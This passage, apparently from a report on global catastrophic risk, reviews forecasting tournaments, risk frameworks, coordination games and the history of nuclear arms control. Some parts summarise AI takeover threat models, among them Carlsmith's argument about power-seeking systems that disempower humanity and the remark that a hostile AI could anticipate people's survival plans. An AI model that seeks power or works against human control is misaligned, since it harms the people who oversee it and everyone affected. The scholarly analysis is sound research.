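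The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 150, and since the participants had heard each other's arguments, missing information alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

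Temperament may explain part of the difference between forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear war and disease, though the evidence on these risks has little in common. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since nobody would prove them wrong for decades. Their evidence is that those most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The same people also overestimated how worried others were.

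Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This could be a reason to trust the lower estimates, although Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored well mainly by accurately predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have discussed forecasting with one another for years.

### What the first results showed

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and on the question of when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average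 probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad result in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

Both groups overestimated progress in clean technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts had expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about clean technology. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general expectation of rapid change.

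Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend. These results support using group medians rather than any one person's forecast.

The institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on the risks up to 2100 and found correlations close to zero. People who forecast AI test scores well were no more optimistic or pessimistic about extinction than others. The accuracy results therefore do not help in choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction and the experts' 3%.

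The mistakes about AI cast doubt on the superforecasters' timing. They gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher the organisers had chosen as judge, would declare by 2030 that human-level AI existed, and they expected almost no catastrophic risk from AI before then. If powerful systems arrive sooner than they thought, their estimates ought to rise, although their answers about a world with such systems suggest a figure nearer 1% than 3%. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts. Most did not, according to Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), and nobody seems to have rerun the full tournament since.

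### Two assessments that include controllability

The forecasts combine danger and response in one number. Two other assessments considered separately how far people could reduce each risk.

*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, covers only risks that people could do something about, so it leaves out nearby gamma-ray bursts. It distinguishes two levels of harm for each risk. The worse level is the end of human life or a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and the lesser is a disaster big enough to start a chain of events that might end that way. Pamlin and Armstrong gave nuclear war a 5% chance of reaching the lesser level within a century but only a 0.005% chance of reaching the worse one. They gave AI 0–10% at both levels because they thought that an extremely intelligent system, if it caused harm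 at all, would be more likely to cause extinction than something milder.

They called these numbers placeholders and hoped later work would replace them. A range as wide as zero to 10% suggests that nobody knew the true figure.

Pamlin and Armstrong also proposed rating each risk by how technically difficult it is to reduce and how difficult it is to get people to collaborate on it. These criteria closely match the two sides of controllability. They offered their chart of the risks only as an example, so their reasons for individual risks are more useful than where the chart places them. Asteroids mainly pose the technical problem of finding them early and learning to deflect them. The danger from climate change depends largely on whether countries coordinate on emissions. AI seemed difficult in both ways, because they expected that neither its developers nor an international regime could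 easily control an extremely intelligent system. They also noted that reducing one risk can change another. For example, an AI system that people did control could help against most of the other dangers on the list.

RAND's assessment, by Willis and colleagues, gave likelihoods where the evidence allowed and rated that evidence, but it did not focus on probabilities. It also listed ways to prevent each danger and to recover from it. The table summarises its findings.

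| Risk | Likelihood | Evidence | Prevention | Response and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Few data and little rigorous modelling | Safer systems, or a pause until safety protocols exist | None listed, because the course of events is too uncertain |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Lower tensions, and fewer and less powerful weapons | Stocks of food and medicine, and plans to keep governments working |
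| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4 °C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker on tipping points | Slower build-up of greenhouse gases | Wider use of existing measures |
| Pandemics | Rising for natural outbreaks | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones | Less risky contact with wildlife and safer laboratories | Faster development of vaccines and treatments |
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and telescope surveys | Deflection, still experimental | Evacuation and greater resilience |
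| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that they occur, weaker on global effects | No credible option | Warnings, evacuation and disaster recovery |

Willis and colleagues can give good figures for asteroids and supervolcanoes, but the evidence is mostly poorer for the dangers that people are making worse. AI stands out because it has neither an estimated likelihood nor a plan for recovery, which leaves prevention as the only defence. Nuclear war might be harder to prevent than the release of an unsafe AI system, but governments know what to stockpile for a nuclear war. Willis and colleagues also allow that ecological damage from a nuclear war could end in extinction, a worse outcome than famine models predict.

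Willis and colleagues at RAND recommend detailed plans where the evidence is adequate and research where it is not. This is sensible for a state risk but less so for a transition risk, since the evidence may arrive after the change has happened. They partly allow for this by also asking governments to adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve.

### Should anyone put numbers on these risks?

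In their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that researchers of similar background and moral outlook dominate the field and rely on subjective probabilities for events with no track record. They wanted more structured ways of gathering expert opinion, more study of why societies are vulnerable, and a larger say for the public.

The tournament addresses some of this criticism, since it gathered opinions systematically and compared specialists with outsiders. But it also supports the complaint about who the experts are. About 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives these risks high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Around half of the experts dropped out before the end, but only a fifth of the superforecasters did. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted by Alexander, recalled noticing nobody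 with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only some of the participants.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5%. Most of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may have been more interested in the question than their colleagues. Expertise in building AI systems also doesn't prove skill at forecasting their effects on society.

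How a survey asks about extinction may affect the estimates more than whom it asks. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed to a public survey the institute had run alongside the tournament. People who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave probabilities of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters would probably be less affected, because they had thought about the topic or were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the tournament asked for percentages, and even an effect a thousand times weaker would change the estimates by a factor of a thousand.

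The philosopher David Thorstad argues, in a series of essays called *Exaggerating the Risks*, that estimates like Ord's are far too high for the evidence behind them. He observes that the highest estimates tend to be for the risks that are hardest to check. Ord's figures follow this pattern, with asteroids at the bottom and AI at the top. But the pattern would also appear if new technologies really were more dangerous than asteroids, because nobody has had long to study those technologies. The pattern is a reason to examine the high estimates closely, but it cannot show that they are wrong.

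The tournament results partly support Thorstad's charge. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the superforecasters' estimate for extinction and about three times the specialists', partly because his definition is broader. His estimate for nuclear war is close to the superforecasters' and well below the specialists', so if his figures are inflated, they are inflated mostly for AI and engineered disease.

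Breaking an estimate into steps makes it easier to criticise. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument about AI into six claims and gave each a probability, conditional on the ones before it:

- By 2070 people will be able to build AI systems that plan and act with great skill (65%).
- They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
- Making such systems safe will be much harder than making systems that merely look attractive to use (40%).
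- Some of the systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
- This will go as far as disempowering humanity permanently (40%).
- The result will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. But raising each by ten percentage points, capped at 100%, gives 13%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.6%. Few people could say confidently whether the third claim deserves 30% or 50%. The estimates of AI risk that Hadshar collected range from 0.0005% to 10%, although they differ in date and definition.

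Ord and other defenders of numbers accept that the uncertainty is great, but argue that people who refuse to give a figure are still making a judgement. A government that spends ten times as much on one danger as on another has judged their relative importance, even if it never writes that judgement down. Words are also easy to misread, since "a small chance" of extinction could mean 1 in 20 to one reader and 1 in a million to another. Explicit numbers at least let people find out where they disagree, as the tournament did on what happens after advanced AI arrives.

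This is a good argument for publishing estimates with their reasoning, but not for treating 2.13% as a measurement. The estimates are most useful where the differences between risks are large and several groups agree on them. Superforecasters, experts and Ord all put the extinction risk from AI well above the risk from nuclear war, and both above the risk from natural disease. It is much less certain whether AI or nuclear war is more likely to kill a tenth of humanity, because the superforecasters and the specialists rank them in opposite order.

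How much to spend on a risk also depends on more than its probability. After the tournament, participants divided an imaginary $10,000 of extra funding among the risks, and both groups gave the largest share to AI. When they instead divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world that had spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear war. Hadshar's explanation is that the superforecasters favored AI for the extra funding because they thought that risk was currently underfunded.

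Researchers spread their attention more widely than the probability estimates might suggest. Jehn and colleagues analysed more than 3,000 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk and grouped those that cite the same works. They found ten clusters, including one on AI and others on climate change, pandemics and the foundations of the field. A small set of authors produced much of this work, and most of it came from the United States and Britain, so the people a survey would count as experts are still a narrow group.

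## Why some risks are harder to control, in theory and in laboratory games

A single probability is little help in predicting where the human response to a danger would fail. Theorists have studied this by dividing a catastrophe into stages and asking who would have to act at each one and what they would gain by acting.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), write the chance that a particular risk causes extinction as

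*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that a catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it then spreads worldwide, and *e* is the chance that a worldwide catastrophe then kills everyone. Prevention lowers *c*, response lowers *g*, and resilience lowers *e*. If the three chances are 10%, 20% and 5%, the risk of extinction is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000.

Halving any one of the three halves the total, but a cut of one percentage point reduces the total more when it is made to a smaller probability. Lowering *c* from 10% to 9% reduces the total to 0.09%, while lowering *e* from 5% to 4% reduces it to 0.08%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of the three probabilities a given amount of money could halve the most times. A large asteroid does worldwide damage at once, so *g* is close to 100% and hard to reduce, and money is better spent on deflection and food supplies.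 For dangers that every layer has a decent chance of stopping, they recommend spending on all three once the budget is large enough, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out.

People's opportunities to limit a catastrophe depend on how its damage grows. An epidemic grows in many moderate steps, and people can slow it at each one. In a nuclear war, a decision by a few people can multiply the damage enormously in a single step, which leaves very few chances to intervene. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class a sudden leap in AI abilities with nuclear war. They add that a hostile AI system, unlike a virus, could anticipate people's plans for survival.

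The formula is exact if *g* and *e* describe what would happen after the earlier defences had failed. It gives the wrong answer if people estimate each layer under average conditions, because whatever broke one layer may have weakened the others. Suppose governments are equally likely to cooperate well or badly in the coming decades. If they cooperate well, the three chances are 2%, 4% and 1%. If they cooperate badly, the chances are 18%, 36% and 9%. The averages are still 10%, 20% and 5%, but the risk of extinction is now 0.29%, nearly three times the 0.1% found by multiplying the averages, and almost all of it comes from the case where governments cooperate badly.

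Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such background conditions risk factors. Regional wars are one example, because they make cooperation harder even if they never spread. A global catastrophe is another, because it could leave people unable to cope with the next one. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly argues for dealing with dangers that probably would not cause extinction themselves, because a civilisation that handles them well will have more resources and better institutions when something worse arrives. The layers can also work against each other, which the formula leaves out. For example, travel restrictions might slow an epidemic but delay research on a treatment.

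### Vulnerability and exposure

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024, first appeared in 2018) divides risk in another way, as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. The hazard is the outside event, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the society it strikes, and exposure is the extent to which the hazard and the vulnerability meet. A strong earthquake kills few people if the buildings are sound or if hardly anyone lives nearby.

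They complain that researchers concentrate on spectacular hazards and neglect the other two terms, although a fairly small shock could bring down a fragile society. Models of famine after nuclear war support this view, since whether billions starve after a large regional war depends heavily on how countries share and use their food.

Liu and colleagues also classify vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some result from omission, such as the lack of any alternative food source for a volcanic winter. Others result from negligence, such as dependence on a few staple crops that a single disease could attack. Governments create some deliberately. For example, a state that keeps its missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack accepts a higher risk of accidental war in return for stronger deterrence. Deliberate vulnerabilities are harder to control because a government will usually defend a vulnerability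 it chose, whereas money and attention may be enough to correct an omission.

Vulnerability has no unit of measurement, so the multiplication is only a way of organising ideas. Liu and colleagues accept that some hazards are so large that the other two terms hardly matter, and they warn that attempts to remove a weakness can create new ones. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions would best withstand various global catastrophes, found nowhere that is resilient to all of them. Australia did well across the widest range but would still need trade and international cooperation. Features that protect people from one catastrophe can make them less able to survive another.

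### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some future invention could defeat any defence that societies now have. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

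Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, and the world cannot reliably solve its most serious coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

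He describes four types of vulnerability. The last column of the table gives a rough match with real risks.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration | Closest real risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it believing it to be safe | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | The early fear that a bomb would ignite the air |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Engineered pandemics |
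| 2a | Powerful actors gain by doing something enormously destructive | Nuclear arsenals that an enemy could safely destroy by striking first | Nuclear war, and a race to build advanced AI |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming of 15 or 20 °C | Climate change |

In Type 1, the more damage a weapon does per use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after one release, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably end within a few years. The novice laboratory trial suggests that beginners with mid-2025 AI models were still far from being able to make such a pathogen.

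Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe. The first is to restrict technology. He thinks stopping all invention would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe, but he supports slowing especially dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones. Another is to change people's motives, which would do little against Type 1. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would lower that risk by only 5–10%. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would need one such person or many thousands. If that uncertainty spans three to six powers of ten, halving the number of willing people covers only a twentieth to a tenth of the range on a logarithmic scale.

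That leaves extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance. Policing addresses Type 1, and global governance addresses conflicts between states and shared problems such as emissions. Some dangers would need both. If one release of a virus could kill billions, a single country that failed to monitor its laboratories and citizens would put everyone at risk.

To illustrate how far such policing might go, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would analyze the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output. He also argues that governments might have to build the system before the danger appeared, because they might have only hours or days of warning.

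One objection to global surveillance is that it creates a catastrophic risk of its own. Bostrom himself warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Such permanent rule would be an existential catastrophe by his definition. If a monitoring system removed a 5% risk of devastation but added a 5% risk of permanent tyranny, it would probably be a bad trade, since people might recover from the devastation. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

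Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that surveillance could increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. Ye Wenjie is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would undermine a policy that relies on catching every such person. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, to identify the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. Publishing such a map could itself be dangerous. Bostrom describes the same difficulty in his story of the easy bomb, in which a physicist cannot persuade colleagues to keep dangerous information secret without revealing it to them.

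Surveillance inside a country also does little about Type 2a, where the government is the dangerous actor. Bostrom thinks such surveillance could even make wars between states more likely. So even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't justify more policing in general. The case for policing is strongest for weapons that small groups could make from materials found everywhere, but no known weapon of this kind could kill a tenth of humanity.

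### Whose effort decides the outcome

In his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett built on earlier work by Jack Hirshleifer to offer a more practical classification, which groups problems by how different countries' efforts combine. The table applies four of Barrett's categories to the risks compared here. Several risks appear more than once because different parts of the problem fall into different categories.

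| Kind of problem | What decides the outcome | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The most successful attempt | Deflecting an asteroid, developing a vaccine, finding a method for making AI safe | Someone has to pay |
| Weakest link | The least careful or least able actor | Laboratory escapes, mirror bacteria, spotting an outbreak early | Some actors cannot or will not meet the standard |
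| Aggregate effort | The total of everyone's efforts | Greenhouse gas emissions, ozone-destroying gases | Each gains by leaving the effort to others |
| Mutual restraint | Whether everyone holds back | Nuclear war, biological weapons, a race to build advanced AI | Each fears that others will not |

Problems that one actor can solve are usually the easiest. If the United States could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, it would have strong reason to do so even if nobody else helped. A single capable country could also carry out solar geoengineering, but that makes the risk harder to control. A country suffering badly from heat might start spraying particles into the atmosphere despite other countries' objections, so the political problem is to restrain it.

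With aggregate efforts, the actor who pays receives only a small part of the benefit. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $20 and saves the world $100 in damage. A country that would suffer 2% of that damage spends $20 to gain $2. The world would be better off if every country made the cut, but this country would do best if all the others did and it didn't.

Weakest-link problems can be easier politically, because each actor may want to do its part if the others do theirs. But success depends heavily on the number of actors. If nine actors each independently have a 99% chance of behaving safely over some period, the chance that all nine do is 0.99⁹, or 91%. With a thousand actors who are each 99.9% reliable, the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. To reach 91% with a thousand actors, each would have to be about 99.991% reliable, which allows roughly one failure in 11,000.

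Nine states have nuclear weapons, while thousands of laboratories handle biological material, although far fewer work with anything that could start a pandemic. This comparison is a reason to keep the number of dangerous laboratories small as well as to make each one safer. It also helps explain why falling costs matter so much for AI and biotechnology. If only a few states can create a danger, they may be able to manage it by negotiating an agreement, but the same agreement could fail if hundreds of companies gained the ability.

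Real actors are not independent. If a thousand laboratories always succeeded or failed together, the chance that all of them were safe would be 99.9% instead of 37%, but any failure would happen at all of them at once. Shared training and inspection probably make actors more reliable overall, while a flaw in software they all use would make them less reliable.

### Why inspection can make an agreement harder

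Mutual restraint usually requires some way to check that others are holding back. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why states have rarely made arms control agreements, when two rivals could in principle agree on the military balance that an arms race would produce and save the cost of the race.

Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal is possible only if monitoring can reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping the agreement, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. An inspector who counts missiles may also learn where they are, and a rival could use that knowledge to destroy them in a surprise attack. For many weapons, no level of inspection may meet both conditions, even if both sides sincerely want a deal. Coe and Vaynman report in an appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

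In Coe and Vaynman's theory, more inspection can destroy an agreement, whereas it would always help if distrust were the only obstacle. New technology could therefore help or hinder such agreements. Satellites that count missile silos can make cheating easier to detect without giving foreigners access to a base. But a sensor that could track every submarine would remove the protection that submarines provide, and Bostrom uses almost that example to show how a first strike could become tempting.

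Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, apply similar reasoning to dual-use technology. States may want to limit its military uses without giving up the civilian ones. How hard this is depends on how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the wider economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating. If the technology is deeply built in, that access reveals more military and commercial secrets. Agreements are hardest to reach when both problems are present.

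Intercontinental missiles are fairly easy to recognise and have few civilian uses. Biological weapons work is much harder to recognise, since the same equipment can grow a vaccine or a weapon. Advanced AI may be harder still, because one model can write ordinary software and find weaknesses in an enemy's network, and companies, hospitals and armies may all use it. Ozone-destroying gases posed little of this problem, since inspecting a refrigerant factory might have exposed commercial secrets but would not have shown an enemy where to strike.

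States can still reach agreements despite this trade-off, because it changes with politics. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can sometimes make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). The timing of agreements is therefore hard to predict from the technology alone.

### The logic of a race

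Fear of a rival can lead people to accept a danger they would otherwise refuse. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead because they feared that Germany was building a bomb and that Hitler would accept a 1% risk.

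Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned this kind of reasoning into a model of AI development in 2013, in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system works well with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, any disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *h*, where *h* measures hostility. If *h* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *h* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

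Suppose two teams both know that the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth almost *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *h*)*s*. The trailing team will therefore cut its safety to win whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*h*. To stay ahead, the leader chooses a safety level of *d*/*h*, or full safety if *d*/*h* is more than 1.

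Although neither team wants a disaster, the chance of one is 80% when the gap is 0.2 and hostility is complete, because the leader's safety level is only 0.2. If hostility falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 60%, and at a hostility of 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe. If hostility is complete and the gap narrows to 0.1, the chance rises to 90%.

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can also increase the danger, as can letting teams know more about one another's abilities. A team that knows it is just behind could win the race with a small cut in safety, while a team that doesn't know where it stands would only slightly improve its chances with the same cut. This complicates the usual case for openness, because information that helps states verify an agreement could make a race more dangerous if there is no agreement.

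The percentages come from the model's assumptions and are not estimates of real AI risk. The model has one race with one winner, and it treats every gain in safety as a loss of speed. In practice, some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. Teams in the model also cannot make agreements, and no government can stop them. The model leaves out some dangers too, such as a losing team that later builds an unsafe system. Under more realistic assumptions, the pressure to cut safety would probably still grow when rivals are close together and each dreads the other's victory.

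### Games about a shared catastrophe

Laboratory games can test whether people respond to such incentives as theorists expect. In one of the best-known, published in 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120 by the end, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each player had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the version of the game.

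If everyone paid the fair share of €2 a round, each player was certain to keep €20. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4 on average when the risk was 90%, €20 when it was 50%, and €36 when it was 10%. Cooperation was therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90%. Even then, only five of the ten groups reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and none at 10%.

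The failures at 90% are the most informative, because everyone in those groups would have been better off if each player had paid a fair share. The zero at 10% is less surprising, since paying cost more than the expected loss. The damage from a real catastrophe, however, could be vastly larger than the cost of preventing it, so even a 1% chance may justify a large effort. Still, the pattern suggests that disagreements about probability can block action. A government that shares the superforecasters' view of AI risk would see much less reason to pay for safety than one that shares the most worried experts' view.

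In 2012, Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how people behave when they do not know where the danger begins, using 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips, the first ten costing €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, everyone lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. Players could announce non-binding proposals and pledges beforehand.

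With a known threshold of 150, a player who expects the others to give 135 chips has a strong reason to give the remaining 15. Those chips cost €6, but giving them earns the player €0.75 and prevents a €15 loss. Most groups in this version avoided the loss. Making its size uncertain, between €10 and €20, had little effect.

In another version the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Cooperation collapsed, and most groups gave fewer than 100 chips, so they were certain to suffer the loss. Players often proposed ambitious targets, then pledged less than the targets required and gave less than they had pledged.

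The reason is that an expensive chip costs a player more than it returns to them. Between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who gives it. The ordinary return adds €0.05, for a total of €0.20. An expensive chip costs €1, so a selfish player keeps it. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so everyone would gain if all ten players gave everything they could. By the same arithmetic, giving an expensive chip would pay off for the player only if the range of possible thresholds were less than about 16 chips wide. In a follow-up experiment in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg did find that groups often avoided the disaster once the uncertainty was small enough.

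This is discouraging for climate tipping points, whose positions scientists know only roughly, and for AI, where nobody knows which abilities would make a system uncontrollable. Research on where a catastrophe begins might help cooperation more than further research on how bad it would be. People can sometimes agree on a clear line even when the real threshold is unknown. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that "no nuclear weapons" is easier for enemies to observe than any limit on how many they may use. Such a rule works if states can recognise a violation and would respond to it, even if nobody knows how many explosions would cause a famine.

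### From students to states

The share of groups that failed in the laboratory cannot be used to estimate how often states would fail. The players were students with €40 at stake, whereas governments are deciding on their weapons or energy supply. The games lasted about an hour, all the players were equally rich, and nobody had to satisfy voters, generals or industries at home. Governments also deal with one another for decades, so they can build trust or punish a broken promise later.

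Experienced negotiators may also behave differently from students, though not always more cooperatively. In 2014 Brad LeVeck and colleagues tested 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or strategy. In the game they played, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The leaders rejected low offers more often than students did. If leaders do the same in real talks, a treaty that benefits every country could fail because some consider it unfair.

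Differences between versions of the same game are better evidence than the success rates. Barrett and Dannenberg drew their students from the same population and changed only what the players knew about the danger, so it is reasonable to conclude that the uncertain threshold caused the collapse. The same reasoning applies to any actor, student or state, that bears the full cost of an effort and receives a small part of the benefit. But governments negotiating a treaty can change those costs and benefits by paying others to contribute or refusing to trade with those that give nothing, which players in these experiments could not do.

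## Case histories of nuclear, biological and chemical arms control

Since 1946, governments have tried to control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through inspections, rewards and punishments. The results range from a plan that never took effect to a treaty under which states destroyed every chemical weapon they had declared. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the purpose, powers and governance of such agreements, and who broke them. The violations are especially informative because they show what inspectors can detect and how other states respond.

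### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons came when only the United States had them. In March 1946 a State Department committee, whose leading scientist was Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone would fail. Reactors and bombs need the same uranium and many of the same plants, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended to do with them. The committee proposed that an international authority own the mines and the dangerous plants, which would make any national enrichment plant a violation, whatever its purpose.

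The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its roughly nine bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls later. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and the talks failed over the next few years.

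Historians disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. Some blame Baruch's terms, above all the loss of the veto, which the Soviet Union relied on in the United Nations because it was usually outvoted there. Others think no terms would have worked because Stalin was determined to have a bomb. He had ordered an all-out programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, so removing the punishment clause would probably not have been enough. American commitment was also limited. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not give up its weapon until it was sure others could not arm.

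Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control suggests another obstacle. Foreign inspectors searching the Soviet Union for uranium and hidden plants would also have learned where its industry was, while only the United States had atomic bombs. Enough inspection to reassure the United States might therefore have made the Soviet Union less safe, even if both had wanted a deal.

*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) argues more generally that a world of sovereign states inclines policy makers to "eternalize" such dangers, meaning they come to see nuclear weapons as compatible with humanity's indefinite survival. It finds the same habit in the climate negotiations of 1987–1992. This may explain why neither side in 1946 bargained as though human survival depended on the result. It is less useful for explaining why later talks succeeded, since the world still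 consisted of sovereign states. Stalin's early decision and the order of the steps seem the most important causes of the 1946 failure. They are hard to separate, because he was racing to match a weapon that the Americans proposed to keep until the last step.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every state has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

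The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards to check whether states are keeping their promise not to build nuclear weapons. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors audit the accounts, weigh and sample the material, seal containers and review film from cameras. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb in time for other states to react. The agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

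Iraq exploited the gap in this system. Inspectors visited its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared material in place, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there and at secret plants elsewhere. The scientists relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, a method so inefficient that the United States had dropped it after the Second World War, and few outsiders were looking for it. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. In June that year, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as one team photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away. Some estimates put Iraq within one to three years of a bomb.

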